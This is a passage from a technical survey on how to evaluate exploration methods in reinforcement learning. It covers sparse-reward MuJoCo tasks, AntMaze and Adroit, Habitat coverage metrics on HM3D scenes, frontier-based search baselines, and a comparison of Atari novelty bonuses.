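| 50 | 3,000 | 2,580 | 4,740 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3,400 | 4,520 | 6,180 | Not reached |
| 200 | 4,000 | 8,440 | Not reached | Not reached |

EMI is the fastest to reach a mean reward of 50 but takes more than twice as long as QXplore to reach 200. A mean reward of 200 requires an average of 200 steps beyond the line, which depends as much on a fast gait as on finding the reward. The number of episodes until the agent first crosses the line would be a better measure of exploration.

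The same paper includes a harder variant, LocalMaxEscape. The agent receives no reward while it stays within one unit of the origin, −1 per step outside that range, and 100 per step once it is five units forward. As with the penalties in Pitfall!, an agent that follows the reward it has seen so far learns to stay where it is.

Other tasks called "sparse" pose a different problem. The sparse HalfCheetah in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021) runs on another simulator, Roboschool, and gives a reward of 2 per step when the robot's forward speed exceeds 2. A short burst of speed earns some reward there, whereas in VIME's version the robot must keep going in one direction.

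*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) uses "MuJoCo (Sparse)" tasks that test discovery even less. They return zero reward on most steps but keep the episode's total reward the same as in the dense version. If Hopper gave its accumulated reward every 20 steps, standing still would still earn about 1,000 points, in 50 rewards of 20. The agent would find it harder to work out which action earned the reward, but it would not have to search for a reward.

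### Mazes, arms and hands

In **SwimmerGather**, which Houthooft and colleagues also used, a two-link swimming robot collects "apples" and avoids "bombs" that it detects with a simulated laser scanner. It has to learn to swim before it can reach anything. Earlier methods with simple action noise made no progress on this task. With VIME, the robot learned coordinated movements without any reward to guide it and began to collect apples.

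**AntMaze** similarly combines walking and navigation. A four-legged robot with eight joints must walk through a maze, and the only reward is for reaching the goal. In an older version of the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* documentation, each action lasts a twentieth of a second, so crossing a maze takes a long series of coordinated actions. The current version offers mazes of different sizes, where the start and goal are both fixed, only the goal varies, or both vary. If the start and goal are fixed, the agent can memorise one route.

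Many published AntMaze results don't test exploration, because the agents learn from recorded data without interacting with the maze. AntMaze first appeared in D4RL, a collection of such data. According to the Farama Foundation's description of the *Ant Maze* datasets, a trained walking policy produced the recordings by following waypoints from a planner to the goal. An agent that trains on them has to combine pieces of recorded routes into a better one, but it doesn't have to discover those pieces itself.

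Another problem with AntMaze is that the ant can sometimes pass through the maze walls, as the GitHub user abagaria reported in *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*. This was rare at first, but an agent trained with a novelty bonus learned to do it more and more reliably. A novelty bonus makes this likely because the far side of a wall is new to the agent, and the shortcut can also raise the success rate. Users can catch this by recording the ant's position in every test episode and checking that no path crosses a wall.

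In the **Fetch** tasks, a robot arm must bring its gripper or an object to a target. The sparse version gives a reward of −1 at every step until the distance to the target is below five centimetres, and 0 after that. The dense version gives the negative distance to the target, so every movement closer raises the reward. Under the sparse reward, an agent that never succeeds receives −1 at every step, which is no more useful as feedback than a constant 0.

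**Adroit** uses a simulated human-like hand with four tasks: opening a door with a latch, hammering a nail, turning a pen to a given position, and moving a ball to a target. In the sparse-reward versions from the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hand*, the agent receives a reward of 10 for success and -0.1 for every other step. Grasping a hammer or a ball requires many joints to move together, so an agent that explores well can still fail these tasks because it can't control the hand.

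Researchers can also leave out the task reward while the agent explores. In the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), the agent first trains without it, for instance on a novelty bonus, and then learns specific tasks. URLB measures how much the earlier training helps with those tasks. A good result may come from wide exploration, better learned features, or skills that happen to suit the later tasks, so a URLB score should appear next to the score of an agent that skipped the first stage.

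### Three versions of Hopper

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested how much a result depends on the version of a task. They ran the same algorithms on three versions of Hopper: the Gym version, the Gym version without the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, and the DeepMind Control Suite version. The Control Suite version has an extra joint in the torso, gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and always runs for 1,000 steps. In this version, a robot that falls early gets zero reward until it gets up.

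The experiments used 30 random seeds and three algorithms that learn from reward. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, no early ending | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solved | Similar | Struggled |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggled | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar | No reward |

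A researcher would conclude from Gym that learning a model helps or at least does no harm, but from the Control Suite that it ruins performance. Neither conclusion holds in general. Voelcker and colleagues note that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper. They kept each algorithm's published settings, which researchers had developed on the Gym version, but moderate retuning didn't fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM.

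Ending an episode when the robot falls helps an agent explore because the robot starts again upright. If an untrained robot falls after 50 steps, it gets 20 attempts to stay up in 1,000 training steps with this rule and only one without it. Voelcker and colleagues tested whether the rule explained most of the gap between the suites, as they had suspected. SAC and ALM scored about the same on Gym without it, so for those two algorithms the cause must be the reward, the extra joint or some other difference.

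The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without any task reward. It trains a set of "skills" and rewards each one for being easy to tell apart from the others. In the original paper's Gym experiments, the robot learned various ways of moving. On the Control Suite, the robot took a different pose for each skill, usually within the first 50 to 100 steps, and then stayed still. Motionless poses are easy to tell apart, and because episodes don't end early, the robot can hold any of them while lying on the ground.

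Voelcker and colleagues attribute the change to early ending, which is plausible, but they ran DIAYN only on the Control Suite and with their own implementation. Running it on Gym with and without early ending would isolate the cause. Their result does show that an exploration method can seem to discover useful behaviour when the environment's settings are partly responsible for it.

### Other differences that look like better exploration

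**Input.** MuJoCo can give an agent the exact positions and velocities of the robot's parts, or camera images. With images, the agent also has to learn to see. Mhammedi and Cohan, whose GowU search also ran on Adroit and AntMaze, list earlier results that differ from theirs in input, reward or both:

| Earlier method | Task | Input | Reward or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrM and MENTOR | Adroit door and hammer | Images | Dense reward |
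| A model-based bonus method from 2024 | Adroit door and hammer | Positions and velocities | Sparse reward |
| Director | A smaller ant maze with coloured walls | First-person images | Sparse reward |
| Goal-conditioned agents, about 65% success | Large AntMaze | Positions and velocities | Fixed start and goal |

None of these is a direct baseline for an agent that learns from images with sparse reward.

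**Noise that lasts.** Random actions take a robot further if it holds each one for several steps. In the random walk above, holding each action for $k$ steps turns $T$ short moves into $T/k$ moves that are $k$ times as long. If each step covers a distance $d$, the typical distance from the start becomes

$$k d \sqrt{T/k} = d\sqrt{kT}.$$

With $k = 16$, the robot gets four times as far, even without measuring novelty. GowU's search holds each random action for three or four decisions, and each decision on AntMaze lasts four frames, so each action lasts 12 to 16 frames. The formula is only a rough guide for a legged robot, because a constant torque can also tip it over. A baseline should still use noise that lasts equally long, because otherwise gains from persistence alone may look like gains from a bonus.

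The number at the end of a task's name is its version, and scores from different versions may not be comparable. Version 1 of the Gym tasks raised the episode limit for robots to 1,000 steps, so a score from version 0 may cover less time. Before version 5, Hopper received its bonus for staying upright even on the step where it fell. The episode normally ends on that step, so the bug added at most one point, but the Farama Foundation reports faster learning since the fix. Version 5 also corrected a contact penalty that had always been zero and a robot whose feet had different friction. The simulator version can also affect results. In version 3 or earlier of Ant, some releases of the software that connects MuJoCo to Python returned zero for all contact forces, according to the Farama Foundation. A paper should therefore name the suite, the task version and the simulator version, and rerun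 its baselines with the same suite and versions.

### GowU on Adroit and AntMaze

Mhammedi and Cohan ran GowU's search 100 times on each of three Adroit tasks and on a large AntMaze, using 16 groups of eight simulated robots. They then trained policies with the same backward algorithm as on Atari. Each policy learned from ten routes, so the cost of a policy includes ten searches:

| Task | Mean frames to first success | Median frames to first success | Median frames of policy training | Policy training compared with ten searches | Final success rate |
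|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 26,797 | 24,142 | 9.9 million | 37 times | 100.0% |
| Door | 272,688 | 224,338 | 27.6 million | 10 times | 98.1% |
| Relocate (moving a ball) | 275,372 | 69,546 | 221.7 million | 80 times | 95.2% |
| AntMaze | 10,161,272 | 8,517,186 | 119.2 million | 1.2 times | 96.1% |

The policies receive only images as input, and according to Mhammedi and Cohan, no earlier method had solved the Adroit tasks from images with sparse reward and without human demonstrations. The success rates are averaged in the same way as the Atari scores. Training continued until the policy succeeded from the start of its routes at least 95% of the time, so a rate near 95% is roughly what this stopping rule would produce. The number of frames that training took is therefore a better measure of a task's difficulty than the success rate.

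The mean for the ball task is four times the median. One of the 100 searches took about 8 million frames and accounts for 29% of the mean. Searches typically found a way to move the ball to its target sooner than a way to open the door.

In addition to the sparse reward, the search on Adroit received a reward of 1 when the hand first touched the door handle, the hammer or the ball. If the hand then lost contact, the search treated that robot as dead. Both signals came from the simulator's exact record of contacts, which the final policy is not given.

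A reward for contact can make the search much easier because it splits one rare event into two more common ones. Suppose one attempt in a thousand leads to contact, and one in a thousand attempts from there completes the task. A search that must do both in one attempt needs a million attempts on average, while one that can save its progress at contact needs about two thousand. Saving states allows this gain only if the search continues from the right state. The contact reward ensures this because GowU always ranks robots by score first.

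Novelty might have led the search to the same states without the extra reward. Mhammedi and Cohan used only Montezuma's Revenge to test which parts of GowU matter, so the contribution of the contact signals is unknown. They acknowledge that the signals go beyond a purely sparse reward, but argue that they are much simpler than the dense rewards other methods need on these tasks. They trained the policies using only the original reward, so the finished policies did not depend directly on the extra signals.

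On AntMaze, GowU's search used no extra reward, but it treated an ant as dead once it flipped over, since it can't get back up. The search measured novelty only on an overhead picture of the whole maze, where the ant's position is probably the main thing that changes. This is close to counting visits to each place in the maze. The final policy received the same overhead view, with a red ball marking the goal, as well as images from a camera following the ant. Solving the maze from these images is therefore easier than finding the way from a first-person view.

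The tasks also differ in how much they change between episodes. In the ball task, the positions of the ball and target change considerably. In AntMaze, the goal moves only slightly around one corner, so the agent can use much the same route each time, despite the word "diverse" in the task's name, antmaze-large-diverse.

### Finding a solution and learning to repeat it

Mhammedi and Cohan conclude that exploration is the easier part because policy training takes far more frames on every task. This is true when training is compared with a single search. When all ten searches are counted, it is still true on Adroit, but on AntMaze the two totals are nearly equal (102 million frames of search and 119 million of training).

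On Adroit, most of the difficulty lies in turning a solution into reliable control, at least for a method that can restore saved states and receives a signal for contact. The clearest example is the ball task, which had a lower median search time than the door task but needed eight times as much policy training. Mhammedi and Cohan also report that no method before theirs had solved the ball task from images, even with dense reward. Dense reward removes most of the need to search, so those agents must have failed for another reason, such as poor vision or control.

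Adroit from images is a poor test of an exploration bonus because an ordinary agent has to find the solution and learn to carry it out with the same policy, and a low success rate doesn't show which of the two failed. AntMaze is a better test because finding the goal takes a large share of the effort. Giving the agent positions and velocities instead of images would remove the problem of vision on either task.

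An evaluator can check a task with two baseline runs before testing any exploration method. One agent trains with dense reward, to show that the learning algorithm can control the robot. The other trains with sparse reward and no exploration bonus, using noise that lasts as long as the noise in the method being tested. The task is suitable if the agent with dense reward succeeds and the agent with sparse reward fails.

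Standard Hopper fails this check because agents without an exploration bonus already solve it. VIME's sparse HalfCheetah passes because SAC and TD3 learn to run with dense reward, but exploring with Gaussian noise almost never reaches the sparse reward. It also takes much less compute than AntMaze, so it is a sensible first test. AntMaze with a varied goal is a good second test, as long as the evaluator reports the number of frames before the first success separately from the final success rate.

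## Habitat with HM3D scenes: measuring the search of unseen houses

Habitat tests how well an agent searches a house it has never seen. The usual score is coverage, the share of the house's map that the agent's line of sight reveals in one episode. Coverage measures search more directly than a game score does, but it also depends on the agent's sensors, the size of the house and the length of the episode. The main Habitat experiments with exploration bonuses leave out frontier-based search, a simple method that needs no training and is hard to beat when the sensors are accurate.

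### The simulator and the houses

*Habitat* (2019) introduced the simulator as a platform for embodied AI, the study of agents that see and act from a particular place in a physical or simulated world. Habitat's simulated camera can produce colour images, depth images and images that label each object at up to 10,000 frames per second, according to *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat* (2020).

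HM3D, short for Habitat-Matterport 3D, is a collection of 1,000 scans of homes, offices, shops and other interiors. Their floor areas range from 49 to 2,172 square metres, and they have between one and 93 rooms. The collection has 800 scenes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, but its makers do not release the test scenes, as AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport Dataset* page explains. Researchers therefore report results on the validation scenes.

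Even though the evaluation scenes are new to the agent, using them to choose a bonus weight or a checkpoint makes the score too high, for the same reason that reporting the best of many Atari checkpoints does. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside some of the 800 training scenes for these choices.

### A typical exploration experiment

Most later work on exploration bonuses in Habitat uses a set-up similar to the one Henaff and colleagues used when they introduced E3B. At each step the agent receives a colour image, a depth image, its position and its compass heading. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10°, or end the episode. Turning to face the opposite direction takes 18 steps, enough to walk 4.5 metres.

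Each episode of training takes place in one of the training houses, and the agent's only reward is its exploration bonus. The agent learns with DD-PPO, a version of PPO that spreads training over many GPUs. Its policy includes an LSTM, a recurrent network that gives it some memory of the episode. After training, the researchers run the agent in validation houses and measure coverage over 100 episodes. This score doesn't include the bonus, so it can be used to compare agents trained on different bonuses.

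### How to compute coverage

The formula is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{revealed area}}{\text{total area}}.$$

Habitat computes the revealed area on a top-down map of the house, divided into small cells. It draws straight lines from the agent across its field of view, using a modified version of Bresenham's algorithm, a standard method for drawing lines on a grid. Each line reveals the cells it crosses until it meets an obstacle. A revealed cell stays revealed for the rest of the episode.

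The map below shows an example house with two rooms and a doorway between them. Each character is a cell one metre wide, and `#` is a wall. The agent, A, faces right and has a 90° field of view.

```
########
#...#..#
#A.....#
#...#..#
########
```

The house has 16 open cells, with nine in the left room, one in the doorway and six in the right room. The agent sees the top right corner of the left room because the line to it from A crosses only open floor. It can't see the top right corner of the right room because the wall beside the doorway blocks the line. Checking every cell this way gives the next map, where `o` is a revealed cell and `?` is a hidden one.

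```
########
#?oo#??#
#Aooooo#
#?oo#??#
########
```

Counting its own cell, the agent has revealed 10 of 16 cells, so coverage is 62.5%. It then walks three cells to the right and stops in the doorway. From there it sees the whole right room, which raises coverage to 14/16, or 87.5%. If it turns round, it also sees the two cells that were beside it at the start, and coverage reaches 100%, even though the agent has stood on only four cells and has never entered the right room.

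The camera's range and field of view also affect the result. *FrontierNet* (2025), which trains a network to detect unexplored areas in camera images, limits depth readings to 3.5 metres. With that limit, the first look in the example would reveal eight cells instead of ten. Coverage scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both use the same range and field of view.

Papers on three-dimensional mapping often measure completeness instead of coverage. Completeness is the share of the scene's surfaces that the agent has captured. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) uses it to score an agent trained in HM3D houses on a curiosity bonus alone. A completeness of 75% is not equivalent to a coverage of 75%, because an agent can see all of a room's floor and miss the far side of the furniture.

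Final coverage also doesn't show how quickly the agent explored. *GLEAM* (2025), which trains simulated drones to map indoor scenes, adds the area under the coverage curve, which measures average coverage over the episode. An agent that climbs steadily to 80% coverage over the whole episode averages 40%, while one that climbs steadily to 80% by the halfway point and then finds nothing new averages 60%.

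### PointNav and ObjectNav

Habitat is better known for two navigation tasks, but a high score on either is weaker evidence of exploration than high coverage is. In PointNav, the agent is given the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point and must stop within 0.2 metres of it. In ObjectNav, it is given a type of object, such as a bed, and must find one.

Researchers score both tasks by the success rate and by SPL, which stands for success weighted by path length:

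$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode $i$ and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path to the bed is five metres and the agent walks 12.5 metres to reach it because it tries the wrong room first, it scores 0.4 for that episode. An agent without a map cannot know which room is right, so a low SPL in a new house can reflect bad luck as well as poor search.

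PointNav requires little search because the agent always knows the goal's distance and direction. It must still get round walls and out of dead ends, but it can ignore most of the house. The task was also close to solved by 2021. Given exact position readings, agents trained on HM3D for 1.5 billion frames succeeded in 99% of HM3D test episodes with depth images and 98% with colour images. They succeeded in every test episode from Gibson, an older collection of scans, and *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* suggests retiring the Gibson test set. Researchers still use PointNav's episodes for other purposes. In 2025, Li trained agents on them with exploration bonuses in place of the task's own reward.

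ObjectNav requires search because the agent doesn't know where the object is. The agent must also recognise the object, and it helps to know how people arrange their homes. When asked for a bed, an agent that heads for bedrooms may do well without exploring thoroughly. An agent may also cover the whole house and still fail because it doesn't recognise the bed.

The task needs scans with labelled objects. AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* page lists 142,646 labelled objects in 216 HM3D scenes. *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (2022) reports that entries to the yearly ObjectNav challenge rose from 400 in 2021 to 1,022 in 2022, when the organisers adopted these scenes.

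More recent work uses the same labelled scenes for longer tests. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) gives an agent a sequence of questions and navigation tasks in one house. This is closer to a test of exploration than a single ObjectNav episode is, because what the agent sees during one task can help with the next.

### The E3B and SOFE experiments

Henaff and colleagues trained agents with E3B, ICM, RND and NovelD on HM3D, with three seeds each, and ran two agents that acted at random. Each training run lasted 225 million steps and took about three days on 32 GPUs. In the validation houses, the E3B agents revealed significantly more of the map than any others. The scores appear only in a chart, so anyone who wants an exact comparison has to rerun E3B.

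Because all four methods used the same policy network and learning algorithm, the result is good evidence that E3B suits new houses better than ICM and RND, whose bonuses are global.

The comparison with NovelD is less clear, because NovelD's results depend on how researchers define a first visit. Comparing whole images was too slow, so the researchers identified each state by a heavily reduced image together with the agent's position and compass heading. An agent can therefore register up to 36 new states by turning on the spot. A version that counted positions alone might have done better, as it did on MiniHack's navigation tasks.

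Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, tried to improve E3B. E3B's bonus depends on a matrix that summarises the episode so far, which the agent doesn't observe. The same view can therefore earn a large bonus early in an episode and almost none later, with nothing in the agent's observations to explain the change. Their method, SOFE, gives the policy the matrix, or only its diagonal, as an extra input, so that the bonus depends only on things the agent can observe.

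They trained E3B with and without SOFE for 10 million steps and measured coverage in 100 held-out HM3D scenes. The agents with SOFE covered more. The matrix records what the agent has already seen, so SOFE also improves the agent's memory, which may account for some of the gain. In a simpler maze task, SOFE helped even agents that already had an LSTM. This suggests that better memory doesn't explain the whole gain, although an LSTM can forget a lot over a long episode.

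The training budget of ten million steps also limits the result. It is less than a twentieth of what Henaff and colleagues used, and Li trained for 100 million steps on the same kind of test. SOFE may help agents learn faster without making the final agent better. Plotting coverage against training steps, up to at least 100 million, would show whether this is so. However, the short run took 31 hours on a single GPU, so a small laboratory can repeat it with more seeds.

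*Remember to be Curious* gives more evidence that both the bonus and the agent need to remember the whole episode. During training, a program builds a 3D model of the house from everything the agent has seen, then predicts the view from the agent's next position. The agent gets a reward if the real image differs from this prediction by more than a threshold. When the researchers limited the model to recent images, exploration became much worse, because places that had dropped out of the model earned a reward again. Agents with more memory of their own also covered more of the house and went in circles less.

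### Position sensing and sliding along walls

The usual set-up gives the agent exact position readings. A real robot indoors often has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, so small errors accumulate. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman tested how much this matters in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020). They used Habitat with Matterport3D, an older collection of 90 scanned buildings, and added a random error of up to 15% to the reading for each movement.

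For a turn of 10°, this error has a standard deviation of about 0.8°. Independent errors grow with the square root of their number, so after 100 turns the agent's estimate of its heading is typically off by

$$0.8^\circ \times \sqrt{100} = 8^\circ.$$

At that angle, the agent misplaces a wall ten metres away by about 1.4 metres, which is enough to close off a doorway on its map.

The learned agents coped fairly well with noise they had not met in training, and their ranking stayed the same at every noise level. Frontier-based search got worse quickly. Exact positions are therefore acceptable for comparing exploration bonuses, but they favour methods that plan on a map. An agent that uses position readings also has an advantage over one that doesn't, such as the agent in *Remember to be Curious*, which receives only colour images after training.

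Sliding is a smaller simplification. When an agent walks into a wall at an angle, Habitat can move it along the wall instead of stopping it. A 0.25-metre step at 30° to the wall carries the agent about 0.22 metres along it. The agent can get through a house by pushing against walls, which would leave many real robots stuck. *Remember to be Curious* cites work by Monaci and colleagues that identified this as a shortcut agents learn. To avoid it, the researchers simulated a drone that stops whenever it touches something. The sliding setting should at least be the same for every method in a comparison, and researchers who make claims about real robots should turn sliding off.

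### House size, floors and faults in the scans

An agent that can reveal 100 square metres in an episode would cover all of the smallest HM3D house and less than 5% of the largest. If the episode is long, most agents finish the small houses and the differences between them disappear. If it is short, even a very good agent covers little of a large house. The results in *Remember to be Curious* show how much the choice matters. The other two agents in the table, Active Neural SLAM and Occupancy Anticipation, build maps and use learned policies to decide where to go. The figures are completeness on HM3D, in per cent:

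| Agent | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Neural SLAM, with depth | 51.0 | 61.5 | 69.7 |
| Occupancy Anticipation, with colour and depth | 52.7 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| *Remember to be Curious* | 56.5 | 66.7 | 74.9 |

The new agent leads Occupancy Anticipation by 3.8 points after 256 steps but by only 0.3 after 1,024, so a paper could show a clear winner or a tie depending on which episode length it reported. To adjust for house size, Ramakrishnan and colleagues divide each agent's score by that of the best *oracle*, an agent that already knows the layout, in the same episode. A score of 0.6 then means the agent achieved 60% of what the oracle did in the same time.

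HM3D's 1,000 scenes have about 1,920 floors, so the average scene has nearly two. In a house with two equal floors, an agent that never finds the stairs can score at most 50% if the total area includes both floors, but it can score 100% if the total includes only the starting floor. Papers handle this differently. *Vision to Geometry* treats each floor as a separate scenario, while *LITE* (2025), a system for exploring buildings with several floors, tests movement between floors in six HM3D scenes.

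The usual position sensor also makes houses with several floors harder for the agent. Henaff and colleagues describe position and heading as three numbers, with none for height, so a bedroom directly above the kitchen has the same coordinates as the kitchen. A bonus that counted visits by these coordinates would record the agent's first visit to the bedroom as another visit to the kitchen.

The scans also have faults. In 440 of the 1,000 scenes, at least 5% of sampled views have noticeable holes or cracks. The agent may see into the next room through a hole in a wall, or its map may show an opening where there is none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that frontier-based search sometimes got stuck at such faults in large Matterport3D buildings. A door that was closed during the scan also stays closed, so any area that can only be reached through it should not count towards the total.

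AI Habitat lists each scene's number of floors and rooms and rates its quality from 1 to 5, based partly on holes, cracks and closed doors. Evaluators can use this information to leave out bad scans or to report results for small and large houses separately. They should fix the list of scenes before running any agent, because a handful of houses can easily happen to suit one method.

### Seeing a room or entering it

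In the two-room example, the agent reached full coverage without entering the second room. *Beyond Frontiers* (2026) reports similar behaviour in FrontierNet, which appears to reach high coverage on HM3D but often stops at the entrance to a room and so fails to capture chairs and beds. The paper presents a competing method, and its criticism refers to three example scenes, but a score based on line of sight does allow this behaviour.

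Whether it is a fault depends on what the exploration is for. Looking in from the door and moving on suits someone who needs a floor plan, but not someone who needs to know what is on the bedside table. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure objects separately and count one only if the agent comes close to it with a clear view. A simple measure to report alongside coverage is the share of reachable floor cells that the agent has stood on, which was 25% in the example.

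The same distinction affects which reward to train on. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared a reward for seeing new areas with a reward for visiting new places. The reward for seeing worked better in a set of small, cluttered homes, where a good viewpoint reveals a lot, while the reward for visiting worked better in the much larger Matterport3D buildings. One reason is that a plain reward for newly seen area gives an agent nothing for retracing its steps. An agent that starts in the middle of a large building and explores one half therefore has little incentive to walk back and explore the other.

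To reduce this problem, they changed the reward so that an area still pays a little when the agent sees it again. If the agent currently sees the set of cells $A_t$, and has seen cell $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, the reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{i \in A_t} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A count-based bonus averaged over everything in view raised the average area score in Matterport3D from 0.54 to 0.58, although the results varied between seeds by more than this gain.

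### Learned agents and frontier-based search

A *frontier* is the boundary between open floor the agent has seen and space it hasn't. Frontier-based search repeats four steps:

1. Update a map of free, blocked and unknown cells from the depth image and the agent's position.
2. Find the free cells that border unknown ones.
3. Choose one of them, often the nearest, and plan a path to it on the map.
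4. Walk there, look around and start again, until no frontiers are left.

After the first look in the two-room house, for example, the agent's cell borders two unknown cells, so the agent would turn to look at them. It would then head for the right room, where the other frontiers are.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with agents that all had the same network and training procedure but different rewards. "Curiosity" is the error of a forward model, much as in ICM. "Novelty" is a count-based bonus on floor cells half a metre wide, and "reconstruction" rewards the agent for views that help it predict what the rest of the building looks like. The imitation agent only copies an oracle's routes. The table gives the area score in Matterport3D relative to the best oracle, first with maps built from depth images and then with exact maps from the simulator:

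| Method | Map from depth images | Exact map |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-based search | 0.579 | 0.748 |
| Novelty | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Coverage (smoothed) | 0.522 | 0.508 |
| Reconstruction | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| Imitation | 0.452 | 0.386 |
| Curiosity | 0.317 | 0.317 |

When maps were built from depth images, only the novelty agent beat frontier-based search. With exact maps, frontier-based search beat every learned agent by a wide margin. Most of the learned agents gained nothing from the exact maps, possibly because they had trained on imperfect ones. In the set of small homes, where the depth readings are noisy, frontier-based search did worse than the agents trained on exploration rewards.

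*LITE* reports the opposite for HM3D. Two versions of frontier-based search did worst because they chose nearby frontiers and left some regions unexplored. A planner that samples possible viewpoints covered about 6% more, and LITE's learned policy also did better than the frontier methods. But LITE's policy chooses where to go on a map, and its training reward includes a frontier term. Its success shows that learning can improve the choice of the next frontier, but not that an agent trained from images on a novelty bonus would beat frontier-based search. *FrontierNet* is a similar hybrid, since it learns to detect frontiers but uses a planner for the route.

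The recent agents trained only on a bonus haven't been compared with a frontier baseline. *Remember to be Curious* leaves out planners on the grounds that it studies learned policies, and the Habitat experiments with E3B and SOFE had no frontier baseline either. These experiments show which bonus trains the better explorer, but not how well that explorer does against a method from the 1990s. A frontier baseline would be easy to add, because it needs no training and the usual set-up already provides depth and position. The count-based novelty reward would be another useful baseline for E3B, since it was the best learned method in Matterport3D and is much simpler than E3B.

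Frontier-based search is the sensible first choice if the goal is only to map a house and the depth and position readings are accurate. Learned agents are easier to justify when the readings are noisy or the robot has only a colour camera.

### Coverage and later tasks

An agent that explores may collect information about this particular house that is useful later, or it may learn skills in training that help it with other tasks.

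Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the first by letting each agent explore a building and then giving it three tasks there: navigating to a point using the map it had built, working out where a photograph was taken, and predicting what it would see from a given place. In Matterport3D, the best method depended on the task. The novelty method found the most objects during exploration. Frontier-based search did best on the photograph and prediction tasks, although its area score was lower than the novelty method's.

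The exploration methods differed less on navigation than on the other measures, and the imitation agent nearly matched the rest despite covering much less area. Efficient navigation depends on information about the obstacles and dead ends along the route, and none of the rewards specifically encouraged agents to find them. Exploring a large open hall, for example, adds a lot to coverage but gives the planner very little useful information.

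The smoothed coverage reward gave similar results. When the area score in Matterport3D rose from 0.54 to 0.58, the navigation score rose from 0.66 to 0.67 and the prediction score stayed at 0.44. These differences are too small to prove much, but they give no reason to expect a few extra points of coverage to improve a later task. A very low coverage score is more informative, because an agent can't use a room it has never seen.

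*Remember to be Curious* tests the second kind of usefulness. After training on curiosity alone, the agent trained briefly on two new tasks, collecting apples and finding the place shown in a photograph. It did better than agents that learned these tasks from scratch. Some of that advantage may come from already knowing how to see and move through houses, which almost any training in Habitat would teach. A fairer control would be an agent first trained on PointNav for the same number of steps. If the curious agent still did better, the gain would be due to what it learned by exploring.

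## Separating the exploration method from the rest of the agent

A new exploration method often comes with a newer learning algorithm, a longer training run or more careful tuning, and any of these can raise the score without improving exploration. In a 2020 study, Ali Taïga and colleagues put six exploration methods into the same Atari agent. Novelty bonuses helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly at all in the other games.

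### One agent, six exploration methods

Every agent in the study used the version of Rainbow from Google's Dopamine library, which adds three improvements to DQN. It learns from three successive rewards at a time, and it estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. It also has a *prioritised replay buffer*, which stores past experience and replays the most surprising parts more often.

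Four of the agents each added a different novelty bonus: RND, ICM or one of two pseudo-counts. One pseudo-count used CTS, a fairly simple statistical model, as its density model, and the other used PixelCNN, a neural network. A fifth agent used noisy networks and a sixth used only ε-greedy. The four bonus agents also took ε-greedy actions, with $\varepsilon$ falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, so comparing them with the sixth agent shows what the bonus adds.

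All agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, five seeds and Rainbow's published learning settings. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then used the same settings on every other game. The average scores on the seven hard games with sparse reward were:

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
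| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |

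On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts scored six to seven times as much as ε-greedy. But RND, from 2018, was hardly better than the CTS pseudo-count from 2016. The bonuses also scored higher than their original papers reported for the same number of frames. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), attributes most of that improvement to Rainbow being a stronger learner than the DQN variants used in earlier work.

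On the other six games, no bonus clearly beat ε-greedy. On Gravitar, ε-greedy even outscored the bonuses, and the gap appeared early. After 50 million frames, ε-greedy had 1,148 points, RND 991 and the CTS pseudo-count 636.

Some of these ties are not very informative, though. Every agent scored close to the maximum on Freeway. None of the six methods found treasure on Pitfall!, so that tie doesn't show that ε-greedy explores as well as a bonus.

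The ranking of methods on Private Eye changes during training. After 50 million frames, ICM had 12,156 points and ε-greedy had 128, so a comparison that ended there would have shown a nearly hundredfold gain. By 200 million frames, the two were level. PixelCNN led at 100 million frames with 26,765 points, but its score had fallen by more than half by the end. With five seeds, a few runs that find or lose a large reward can probably cause swings this large.

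### The full set of 60 games

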